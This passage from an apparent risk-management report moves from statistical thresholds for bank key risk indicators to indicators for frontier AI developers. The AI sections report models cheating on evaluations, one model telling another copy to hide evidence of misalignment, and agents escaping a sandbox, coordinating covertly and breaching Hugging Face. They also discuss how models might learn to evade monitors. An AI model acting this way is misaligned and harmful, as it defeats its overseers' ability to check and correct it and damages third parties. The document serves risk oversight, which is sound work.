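where λ is the monthly average. For the bank λ is 4. Adding up the chances of 8, 9, 10 and so on gives about 5 per cent, so the bank will see eight or more mistakes in about one month in 20 even if nothing has changed. The table compares several thresholds. Its last column gives the chance that the bank gets an alert in a given month after the true average has doubled to 8.

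| Alert at | False alarm in a month, one indicator | At least one false alarm among 20 indicators | Alert in a month after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.1% | 65% | 55% |
| 9 | 2.1% | 35% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 15% | 28% |
| 12 | 0.1% | 2% | 11% |

The third column assumes that the company has 20 independent indicators like this one. With a threshold of 8, at least one of them will give a false alarm in about 65 per cent of months (1 − 0.949²⁰). If the rate behind one indicator has doubled, only about 36 per cent of the alerts will come from that indicator. Managers who investigate will usually find nothing, and the Institute warns that people who get too many false alerts start to ignore all alerts.

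With a threshold of 10, about 65 per cent of the alerts would be real. But the bank would take an average of three and a half months to notice that the rate had doubled, compared with less than two months at the lower threshold. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how much harm another month of mistakes would do.

A company can use both a low and a high threshold, with a small response at the low one and a larger response at the high one. At eight mistakes, the team leader could spend an hour reading the cases. At ten, the head of payments could bring in extra staff. The Institute describes a similar scheme for a company that normally has between 50 and 100 open complaints a month. Local managers must act at 100, the division hears about it at 120, and general management at 150. Each response needs a named person and a deadline, because otherwise nobody may act on the alert.

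The percentages in the table assume that mistakes occur independently and that their true average is known. But mistakes often come in groups, for example when a clerk copies the same wrong account number twice. If they always came in pairs, the bank would reach eight by chance in about 14 per cent of months, not 5. If the bank recorded 24 mistakes in six months, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.6 to 6 a month. If it were 5, a threshold of 8 would produce false alarms in 13 per cent of months. A company that bases a threshold on a few months of data should therefore recalculate it as more data come in.

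### Using several months or several signals

A single month contains little information when the average is only four, so the bank can do better by looking at a longer period. The next table shows how four alert rules would perform over a quarter.

| Alert rule | False alarm in a quarter | Alert in a quarter after the rate doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Any month with 8 or more | 15% | 91% |
| Any month with 10 or more | 2.4% | 63% |
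| Two months running with 8 or more | 0.5% | 43% |
| A quarterly total of 21 or more | 1.2% | 76% |

The quarterly total produces half as many false alarms as the monthly threshold of 10 and is more likely to catch the change. But if mistakes jumped to 20 in January, the bank shouldn't wait until the end of March to find out why, so it also needs a high monthly threshold. The Institute calls the rule about two months in a row a "repetitive touch" trigger. It suits risks where a false alarm is expensive and waiting another month does little harm.

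The Institute also recommends looking for trends. If open complaints go from 50 to 60, 70 and then 80, managers may want to act before the number reaches 100. That is sensible when the rise is this steep, but a rule that responded to any four rising numbers would give many false alarms. Four different numbers can come in 24 orders, only one of which rises throughout, so a stable process will produce such a run about 4 per cent of the time.

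Combining signals can also reduce false alarms. The bank might act only if vacancies and rushed checks both cross their thresholds. If each crosses by chance in 5 per cent of months, and the two are independent, both will cross in only 0.25 per cent of months. But the bank would then miss any problem that affects only one signal, such as a fully staffed team that has grown careless. It should keep a separate alert for each signal and use the combination for more drastic steps, such as stopping large payments until someone rechecks them.

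### How indicators fail

Many companies choose an indicator because they already have the data. *Causal analysis of operational risk for deriving effective key risk indicators* calls this typical of financial institutions and adds that they often make up for weak indicators by tracking more of them. Kim and Won (2011) report in *Supervising Operational Risks* that 18 banks surveyed by South Korea's financial regulator in 2010 had an average of 193 KRIs each. Managers tracking that many can expect several false alarms every month, even if each threshold is fairly strict. Richard Cech, a senior US bank examiner, complained in *Fed examiner calls on banks to rethink KRIs* that banks' KRIs often don't accurately reflect the underlying risks.

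Before the explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in March 2005, managers were watching the wrong indicator. Workers overfilled a tower while restarting part of the plant, and the fuel that escaped caught fire, killing 15 people and injuring 180. The US Chemical Safety Board reported in 2007 that managers had relied on the site's low rate of personal injuries as a sign of safety. Injury rates are easy to obtain, but they mostly reflect accidents such as falls, which have different causes from explosions. The Board also found that most of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years had involved abnormally high pressures and liquid levels. A count of such start-ups would have been a much better key risk indicator.

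A company can also weaken an indicator by loosening its threshold after a breach. After three months with 8, 9 and 8 mistakes, the bank's head of payments might say that the business has grown and raise the threshold to 12. If the error rate has in fact doubled, the chance of an alert each month falls from 55 to 11 per cent. Silicon Valley Bank got a similar result by changing an assumption about deposits while leaving its limit alone. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, especially for a new indicator, and the Institute expects companies to tighten their thresholds as they get better at managing risk. Someone other than the person responsible for the breach should approve any change, and the company should keep reporting against the old threshold for a few months to show the effect.

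Staff may also manage the number instead of the risk. The Institute cites Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. If the bank bases bonuses on the number of wrong-account payments, the team has a reason to fix mistakes by telephone before anyone logs them. The recorded number might fall from four a month to one while just as much money goes to the wrong accounts. The bank could catch this by comparing the team's figures with customer complaints and with payments that other banks return, since the team controls neither.

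The Institute suggests another check to detect managers who let a problem grow almost to the threshold before bringing it down. The company gets an alert if more than four reports in a year come within 10 per cent of the threshold, even if none crosses it.

Composite indicators, which combine several measures into one score, can hide a serious problem in one of them. Kim and Won rated 30 indicators from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and averaged the ratings. If 29 of the ratings stay at 3 and the rating for internet-banking failures worsens from 3 to 5, the average rises only from 3.00 to 3.07. If another indicator improves from 3 to 1 at the same time, the average doesn't change. A board that wants a single score should also see the worst individual ratings.

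### Whether indicators predict losses

There is little evidence that KRIs predict losses. Kim and Won compared their index with the number of operational losses above 10 million won that six large Korean banks had reported to an industry database, using monthly data from January 2007 to June 2010. The index had little relation to the number of losses in the same month, but it explained 35 per cent of the variation six months later.

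This result is encouraging but weak. Kim and Won chose the six-month gap because the correlation was highest there, and they didn't test it on later data. They also set the rating bands using figures from the whole period, which nobody would have had in 2007. The 42 months include a financial crisis and leave only about 36 pairs of observations. The reported figures don't quite agree, since the correlation of 0.53 would explain about 28 per cent of the variation. Kim and Won say it may be too early to judge the index. Even if the result holds, it applies to an average of 30 indicators across six banks, so it doesn't show that any one KRI would have warned any one bank.

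A larger study, *Predicting Operational Loss Exposure Using Past Losses* (Curti and Migueis, 2016), tested a simpler indicator, a bank's own past losses. It used data on 31 large US bank holding companies, going back as far as 2000, to estimate the annual loss that a bank would exceed only one year in 20. This estimate was about $4.6 million higher for each additional loss above $100,000 that a bank had suffered in an average year. The number of past losses was still a good predictor after accounting for the bank's size, its appetite for risk and supervisors' ratings of its management.

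A count of past losses is a lagging indicator, so these results suggest that companies shouldn't dismiss lagging indicators just because they describe the past. Frequent losses may be a sign of poor controls, which usually take time to improve. But the study doesn't test staff turnover, rushed checks or most of the other signals companies use as KRIs. It also doesn't show that banks monitoring their loss counts had fewer losses.

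Banks have had trouble putting KRIs into practice. In 2014, 60 large banks in 20 jurisdictions rated their own practices for the Basel Committee's *Review of the Principles for the Sound Management of Operational Risk*. Risk and performance indicators scored lowest of all the tools for managing operational risk. More than half of the banks had not fully introduced them in every business line, and a significant number said they needed to review their indicators and thresholds more regularly. A few had not introduced them at all because the capital rules that applied to them didn't require it.

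With so little outside evidence, a company has to test its own indicators. Beasley and colleagues recommend continually assessing how well each KRI predicts. The bank could record every alert and every large loss, and check once a year how many losses followed an alert and how many alerts led staff to a real problem. If only one of six large losses followed an alert, the bank should replace the indicator or change its threshold. For a type of loss that has never happened, the bank can test only the earlier steps that would lead to it, such as whether staff rush their checks when the team has more vacancies.

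## Key risk indicators for frontier AI developers

The worst harms from AI have never happened, so a frontier developer has to base its key risk indicators (KRIs) on the steps that would lead to them. It can measure what its models can do, how often its safeguards fail, how its own agents behave and how much of that behaviour its staff can see. Developers have published some of these figures, but have rarely said at what level they would act.

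### Dangerous capabilities

Tests of dangerous capabilities are the main indicator in most safety frameworks. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI rates a model "high" in cybersecurity if, for example, it can automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. A "critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, which was ready by June 2026, as high. In August it said it could not rule out that its next major model, Astra, was critical, and in September it confirmed that Astra was.

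Critical is the highest rating, so a later model that was ten times better at hacking than Astra would also be rated critical.

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, become less useful as models approach the maximum score. Cybench has 40 hacking challenges, according to xAI's December 2025 framework. Once a model solves 38, a later model can beat it by at most two, even if the later model is much more dangerous. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, notes that GPT-4 had largely saturated the benchmarks that researchers used for GPT-2 and GPT-3. New models arrive every few months, so a test can stop being useful between two annual reviews. A developer should commission a harder test when a model scores above, say, 80 per cent, and run both tests on the same models for a while to compare the scores.

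Pachocki expects perplexity, the measure OpenAI has proposed for shared limits, to stay informative for longer. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options a model is choosing between when it predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. OpenAI reports its logarithm, which was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A recent model, at about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 for GPT-3.5 to 2.1 for the recent model.

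Pachocki expects more "transformative capabilities" at perplexity scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but he doesn't know what they will be. That limits the usefulness of perplexity as a KRI, because a risk owner can't tell from it whether to prepare for cyberattacks or biological weapons. Nobody knows the lowest achievable score either. If the floor is 0.6, going from 0.76 to 0.69 would remove 44 per cent of the remaining error, but if the floor is 0.5, it would remove only 27 per cent. Near the floor, small improvements in the score could mean large gains in ability.

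Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one of several measures. He quotes a METR employee who prefers it to computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

### Three results for one model

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

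The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, it hid code in its draft submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The result depended on how METR counted those attempts.

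| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other test scores supplied by OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to block conclusions based on confidential information, although METR says the company's review did not change its conclusions.

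Counting cheating as failure makes sense when testing whether a model can do honest work. It is less suitable for a risk indicator, because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it properly, and finding a way around the rules is itself a dangerous skill. If a company had set a threshold of 40 hours, its choice of how to count cheating would have decided whether the model crossed it. The company should choose the method before the test, report the results under the other methods as well, and track the rate of cheating as a separate indicator.

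### Failures of safeguards against misuse

A safeguard's failure rate is a key control indicator (KCI), and a rising rate also indicates rising risk. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports the share of harmful requests that the model answers, both with and without a set of jailbreaks. In chat, the model refused almost all harmful requests, even with the jailbreaks. But each jailbreak is a single message, so the result could understate what an attacker could achieve over a long conversation. xAI also tests for prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains hostile instructions.

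In its December 2025 framework, xAI set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers when someone presses it to lie.

These limits were loose. If a model answers 5 per cent of restricted questions and each rewording succeeds or fails independently, someone who tries 20 wordings of a question has a 64 per cent chance of getting an answer. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version with the same limits, points out that xAI did not say whether the first limit applied to jailbreaks.

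xAI also treated the honesty limit flexibly. It said the MASK results of a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, raised no serious concerns because it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. But the limit contained no exception for coding models, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* notes.

In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI (2026) drops both limits and doesn't replace them with other numbers. It promises to release a model only if the risks are acceptable, after allowing a "margin of security", and to base the decision on all the evidence. This lets xAI consider evidence beyond two test scores, but outsiders can't check the new criteria or argue for stricter ones as they could with the old limits.

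### Agents inside the company

The most direct indicator of misalignment is how often a developer's own agents do things they have no permission to do. METR reports that incidents OpenAI shared with it included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. OpenAI also reported more attempts to deceive or get around restrictions, but METR's published account gives no rate. A raw count of incidents would be hard to interpret, because it rises when a company runs more agents or monitors them better. A developer should report confirmed incidents per million monitored tasks, along with the share of tasks it monitors.

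OpenAI has described the coverage of its monitoring system, which it expanded after its agents escaped a sandbox in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also covers "most workloads" for models more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) added that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

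A register should include the actual percentage of monitoring coverage, because "most" could mean 55 per cent or 99 per cent. Even full coverage shows only that a monitor received the data, not that it would detect sabotage.

Security events provide a more practical test, especially if the company records how long it took to notice them. In September, a model in training used an error in the system that looks up internet addresses to reach the live internet. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. When OpenAI replayed the July incident through its new monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face.

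The September result is the stronger evidence, because OpenAI had already studied the July attack when it built the new system. But detection times can only include detected breaches. If a company notices nine breaches within 15 minutes and misses a tenth for six months, its average detection time will look excellent until it finds the tenth. Staged escapes avoid this problem, since the testers know about every attempt. OpenAI regularly has its strongest models try to break out of its research systems, so it could publish the share of attempts that succeed and the share that its monitors catch.

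### Whether tests and monitors still work

Some indicators, such as the rate at which models recognise tests, show when others are becoming unreliable. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, including reasoning about the test environment, but gave no rate. Pachocki expects models to recognise tests more often as perplexity falls, and expects today's methods of checking alignment to get worse.

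The simplest way to estimate how often a model recognises a test is to count the test transcripts in which it writes that it may be in one. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so a falling count might mean either that the tests have become more realistic or that the model has stopped commenting on them. Running the same count on real work helps show whether the model can tell the two apart. If it suspects a test in 30 per cent of tests and 25 per cent of real tasks, its remarks show little ability to do so. If it suspects a test in 30 per cent of tests but only 1 per cent of real tasks, it can often recognise tests, and the company should trust its good behaviour in them less.

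Another indicator is how readable a model's reasoning is. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, and evaluates it during training and before release. OpenAI wants the first industry-wide limit on AI development to depend on whether developers can reliably monitor their models, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Pachocki's essay gives no figure for the limit or the required quality of monitoring. Readable reasoning alone doesn't make monitoring reliable, because a model could give a plausible explanation that omits its real reason.

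Training against an indicator can make it useless. Suppose a model commits 100 violations a month and a monitor catches 90. The developer then penalises the model in training whenever the monitor catches a violation, and the number caught falls to 20. The model may now behave better, committing about 22 violations, of which the monitor still catches 90 per cent. Or it may still commit 100 and have learned to hide more of them. The indicator is 20 in both cases, but undetected violations would have fallen from ten to about two in the first case and risen to 80 in the second.

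For this reason METR welcomed OpenAI's decision not to train against its models' written reasoning. It was even somewhat reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious faults, since they suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. METR might worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) includes a section on monitoring agents without giving them an incentive to evade the monitors.

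The objection is serious, especially for indicators that depend on a model's words or its behaviour in tests. It is much weaker for a data centre's record of computing hours, which the model can't edit. A developer can also reserve some monitors for measurement and never use their results in training. Even then, if it discards every version of a model that a reserved monitor flags, it may gradually select versions that evade that monitor. It should therefore replace the reserved monitors from time to time and test whether they catch staged violations.

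### AI's share of AI research

When AI speeds up AI research, every other risk can grow faster. A model reaches OpenAI's high threshold for self-improvement if, compared with 2024, it helps the company's researchers as much as giving each of them a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant would. The leading indicator for the critical threshold is an agent that outperforms human research scientists. The lagging indicator is a generational improvement, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 (for example, four weeks), at a pace that can be sustained for several months.

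*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the lagging version comes too late. At five times the 2024 pace, seven months would bring 35 months of progress at the 2024 rate before anyone declared the threshold crossed. The post adds that OpenAI doesn't define a generational improvement or say how many months "several" means. It also objects that no outside evaluators assessed self-improvement for GPT-5.5. METR did give an outside view on GPT-5.6 Sol, saying it believed the model was below the critical threshold.

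Anthropic has used a twofold acceleration as its threshold, which would give an earlier warning but is harder to measure. METR's November estimate for Anthropic was so uncertain that the company could have been well below or well past the threshold.

The critique proposes halting development when a model's time horizon, measured by an independent body, reaches two months (about 350 working hours). GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 3 per cent of that threshold when its cheating was counted as failure and more than three-quarters when it was counted as success. An independent body would remove the conflict of interest, but it would still need longer tasks and a rule for scoring cheating.

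A simpler measure is the share of code that AI writes, which xAI said in December 2025 it would assess. This is easy to count but can exaggerate how much AI speeds up research. If coding takes 40 per cent of a project's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the project still takes 64 per cent as long as before, so it is only about 1.6 times faster even if AI writes nearly all the code.

### Staff reports, late repairs and outside signals

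Staff may notice a problem before any test detects it. xAI lets employees report breaches of its framework anonymously and lists warnings from staff among the ways it finds serious incidents. But an absence of reports could mean either that a company has no problems or that its staff are afraid to speak up. The number of reports is easier to interpret alongside the kind of anonymous staff survey that the EU's Code of Practice suggests.

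Overdue safety actions are easier to count because counting them doesn't require a model of catastrophe. If a risk register lists a monitoring gap for engineers to close by 30 November and the gap is still open on 15 December, the risk has lasted longer than planned. Managers can hide the delay by changing the deadline, so delays should always be measured from the original date.

External signals can reveal failures that internal monitoring misses. xAI's current framework includes watching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns in how people use its models. A rise in AI-written malware wouldn't show which developer's model wrote it. A better indicator is the share of confirmed misuse cases reported by outsiders that the developer had already found. If it had found 9 of 12 cases last quarter and only 4 of 12 this quarter, its monitoring has probably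 worsened, even if its own count of misuse has fallen.

### Setting thresholds early

A threshold has to leave enough time to respond. If a capability doubles every d months, and t is the time between tests plus the time needed to build a safeguard, then

warning threshold = dangerous level ÷ 2^(t/d)

Suppose a developer decides it needs stronger safeguards before a model can carry out hacking tasks that would take an expert 40 hours. It tests its models every three months, new safeguards take two months to build, and the length of task its models can manage doubles every four months. In the worst case, a model reaches the warning threshold just after a test, and the company needs five months to find out and respond. In that time the task length grows by a factor of 2^(5/4), or about 2.4, so the threshold should be about 17 hours. If the safeguards took six months to build, the threshold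 would have to be about 8 hours.

The company should compare the threshold with the top of its estimated range. METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, which would be below a 17-hour warning threshold, but the range extended to 40 hours. OpenAI was similarly cautious with Astra. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the preliminary evidence made its work on monitoring and containment more urgent before the company had confirmed the rating.

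### Six indicators with thresholds

The table shows how a hypothetical developer might set its thresholds. An amber result triggers an early, limited response, while every red result triggers a stop or restriction and a report to the chief risk officer.

| Indicator | Amber | Red | Person told | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longest hacking task the model completes half the time, using the top of the range | 17 hours | 40 hours | Head of misuse safeguards | Amber: start building stronger safeguards. Red: delay release until they pass their tests |
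| Staged misuse attacks that succeed, out of 600 | 1 | 2 or more | Head of misuse safeguards | Amber: fix the weakness and repeat the trials. Red: limit the model to vetted customers |
| Confirmed unauthorised actions by internal agents in a month | 8 or more, or none | Any that reaches an outside system or conceals evidence | Head of research | Amber: review the cases, or test the monitors if there were none. Red: suspend the agents involved |
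| Share of agents' running time that is monitored | Under 99.9% | Under 99% | Head of security | Amber: account for the missing hours within a day. Red: shut down unmonitored agents |
| Staged sabotage that monitoring and code review catch, in 200 attempts | Under 87% | Under 84% | Head of research | Amber: find the cause. Red: remove agents' access to training code |
| Longest delay to a safety action, from its original deadline | 14 days | 30 days | Chief risk officer | Amber: the owner explains the delay. Red: stop the work that the action was meant to make safe |

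The hacking thresholds come from the calculation above. The misuse thresholds come from the earlier example, in which safeguards could miss at most 1 per cent of attempts and one success in 600 reduced the safety margin. Two successes in 600 support only the conclusion that the miss rate is below about 1.05 per cent, and that bound is above the 1 per cent limit.

The company's agents do about the same amount of work each month and normally commit four confirmed violations. As with the bank's misdirected payments, eight or more would occur by chance in about 5 per cent of months. A month with none would occur by chance about 2 per cent of the time, so the company investigates any such month in case its agents have learned to avoid the monitors. The red threshold depends on the kind of violation, since one attack on a hospital is more serious than ten attempts to open the wrong folder.

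As an example of monitoring coverage, suppose agents run for a million hours a month. Leaving 0.1 per cent of those hours unmonitored would be equivalent to one agent working unsupervised for six weeks without a break. At 1 per cent, about 14 agents could run unmonitored all month. The company takes the total hours from the data centre's records so that they include unregistered agents.

The sabotage thresholds come from the earlier misalignment entry, in which monitoring and code review missed 10 per cent of harmful changes. The overall risk would reach its tolerance if they missed 16 per cent, so the red threshold is a catch rate of 84 per cent. If the system still caught 90 per cent, an amber threshold of 90 per cent would cause a false alarm in nearly half of all tests, while a threshold of 87 per cent would cause one in about 1 test in 15.

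The limits on delays allow for a routine slip of two weeks. A capability that doubles every four months grows by about 19 per cent in a month, so a safeguard that is a month late may be applied to a stronger model than its designers expected.

The table has no threshold for AI's share of research, because the available estimates are too uncertain to trigger a fixed response. The company can still use these estimates to adjust the first row. If faster research cut the doubling time for hacking ability from four months to two, the amber threshold would have to fall from 17 hours to about 7.

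## Reporting cycles and escalation

When an indicator in the hypothetical developer's table turns red, staff have to respond immediately. Most other news about risk can wait for a scheduled report.

In a typical reporting cycle, each team updates its register entries and indicators every week. The risk function (the staff who work for the chief risk officer) checks and combines them every month. Executives discuss the results and resolve the issues they can, and the board receives a summary every quarter.

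Escalation skips most of the steps in the regular reporting cycle. An escalation rule needs a named person, a deadline, and an action that follows if that person doesn't answer. Companies can easily forget the last of these. If the rule is only to tell the head of security, and she is on a plane, the AI agents that prompted the escalation keep running.

### What a useful report contains

Readers of a periodic report need to know what has changed, which limits the company has breached, which actions are late and what they have to decide. The table shows part of an invented quarterly report on the risk that a model sabotages its successor.

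| Part of the report | Entry |
|---|---|
| Changes | Monitoring and code review caught 85% of staged sabotage, down from 90%. The estimated risk rose from 0.05% to 0.075% a year; the tolerance is 0.08% |
| Breaches | For six days, 0.3% of agents' running time went unmonitored. The head of security should have accounted for it within one day |
| Overdue actions | A repair to the code-review system is 22 days late, measured from its original deadline |
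| Decision requested | Should agents lose access to training code until the repair is finished? This would delay the next model by three weeks. The risk owner recommends it |

Bad news can disappear from reports even if everyone is honest. Suppose the engineer who ran the sabotage tests adds that the staged attacks were probably too easy. The risk function shortens her account to "monitoring amber, repair under way". The executives' version lists ten green risks and two amber ones, and the board reads that all risks are within tolerance. Each summary is accurate, but the board never learns that the 85 per cent may be too high. If each of three summaries keeps four out of five warnings, about half the warnings reach the board.

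A company can reduce this loss of detail by sending red results, overdue actions and changed thresholds to the board in the risk owner's words. Directors could also pick a random register entry each quarter and question its owner directly. This would take an hour and show them how much the summaries leave out.

### Reporting cycles at AI developers

The main reports differ in how often they appear and who receives them. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models.

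| Report | Interval | Recipient | Reason for an earlier update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Report | Three to six months; the first two appeared in February and August 2026 | The public, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | New risks from an individual model |
| OpenAI's Capabilities and Safeguards Reports | Tied to model releases | The Safety Advisory Group | A model reaches the "critical" threshold during development |
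| Model report under the EU's Code of Practice | Before release; OpenAI then considers an update every six months | The EU's AI Office | A material change in the model or its use, or a serious incident |
| Internal-use summary under SB 53 | Three months, or another reasonable schedule that the developer gives the state in writing | California's Office of Emergency Services | The developer sends written updates as appropriate |

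Anthropic changed its reporting rules several times in 2026. According to its log of amendments, an April version of its Responsible Scaling Policy let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The Trust's approval power makes it harder for Anthropic to choose a sympathetic reviewer. The April version also required the company to brief the Trust regularly. A May version refined the rules for updates between reports.

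Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out its safety goals. In April it said it had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious research projects and finishing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Both goals measured activity, and a company can launch a project without reducing risk. Anthropic replaced the launch goal with more detailed goals for the projects, which should make progress easier to judge.

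OpenAI lists three cases in which it will not consider a six-monthly update to a model report necessary: the model's abilities haven't materially changed, the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code, or a more capable model is due in less than a month. The third exception lets OpenAI avoid writing a report that will soon be out of date. But customers may keep using the older model after the new one is released, and if the launch is delayed, the old report stays out of date for longer.

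### Whether a quarterly cycle is fast enough

If a problem arises at a random time in a 90-day reporting cycle, the cycle ends 45 days later on average. If the report then takes three weeks to prepare, the board hears about the problem after an average of 66 days. A system that changes every week will have changed about nine times by then.

Reporting more often can make the reports worse. Anthropic's first policy called for evaluations every three months. In 2024 the company finished a round three days late because its staff wanted more time to draw out the models' full abilities. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The longer interval is reasonable for tests that take weeks, but a capability that doubles every four months would grow about 2.8-fold between evaluations instead of 1.7-fold.

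A quarterly cycle suits decisions about tolerances, budgets and late repairs, but changes to the models should trigger their own reviews. OpenAI's framework allows for this through lighter evaluations when the company releases an updated model or has reason to think a model's risks have changed. Even a weekly report would be too slow for an agent that is already outside its sandbox.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

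OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, about six weeks after staff saw the first warning signs, according to the company's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and found cases of agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to a cybersecurity evaluation. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop.

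On 5 July, after a shared software service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline that day and repaired it. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents regained internet access on 8 July.

The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know at the time about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered. The repairs dealt with a compromised piece of software, but agents that cooperate to get around restrictions also belong in the register's misalignment entry, which has a different owner. OpenAI now says such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company also concedes some early signals could have led to a faster response.

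OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to analyse the incident independently, but limited the analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This excluded the May observation and the June decision. OpenAI itself disclosed both and says it is still reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents. An outside review of what OpenAI did in May and June would have been at least as useful as one of the attack, because those were the company's best chances to prevent it.

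Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's security tool raised another alert at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool. On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI then realised that both companies were investigating the same attack, according to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against Hugging Face*.

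On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack and said it was regularly briefing the board's Safety and Security Committee on the new controls (OpenAI, 2026). By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack. Four days later it shut down another checkpoint from the same family, which it had identified only after the main shutdown. A complete inventory of checkpoints would have made that one easier to find.

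### Astra and the pauses

OpenAI's next major escalation followed a threshold it had published in advance. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, describes evaluations of Astra "over the past few days". The night before, OpenAI had concluded that it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level. It paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls. After more tests, OpenAI confirmed the critical rating on 1 September and judged Astra's safeguards good enough for release.

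OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful behaviour, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and some smaller ones for longer. OpenAI attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and the Astra results.

OpenAI's monitoring detected a model in training reaching the internet on 20 September, while the run was still going. The Chinese technology outlet IThome (2026) reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. Later that month Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), relayed a report that OpenAI had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI did release other GPT-6.1 models.

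The table compares the decisions. OpenAI's posts attribute the later pauses to the company and don't name the people who decided on them. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, leadership makes the final decisions on safeguards, and the board committee oversees those decisions.

| Signal | Time to a decision | Who decided | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May: staff see the message board and unauthorised internet access | No decision to stop in OpenAI's account | An internal team had the information | No written trigger in OpenAI's account |
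| 27 June: security alert | OpenAI gives no time; the evaluation continued | On-call staff | Judgement |
| 5 July: alert after a service crashes | Service offline the same day; evaluations resumed after two days | Incident responders | Judgement |
| 19 July: security alert | Five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluation; six days to stop all work on the model | Incident responders, then the company | Judgement |
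| Early August: Astra's test results | A few days | The company, using tests and expert assessments | Written "critical" threshold |
| July and August: the attack, then Astra's results | Two-week training pause; largest run on hold until 28 August | The company | Mainly judgement about security and alignment |
| 20 September: a model reaches the internet | 15 minutes to an alert and three more to human review; then an 11-day pause | A human responder, then the company | Monitoring alert, then judgement |
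| September: GPT-6.1 Astra exceeds its authorised scope in tests | Before the planned October release | The company | Apparently judgement |

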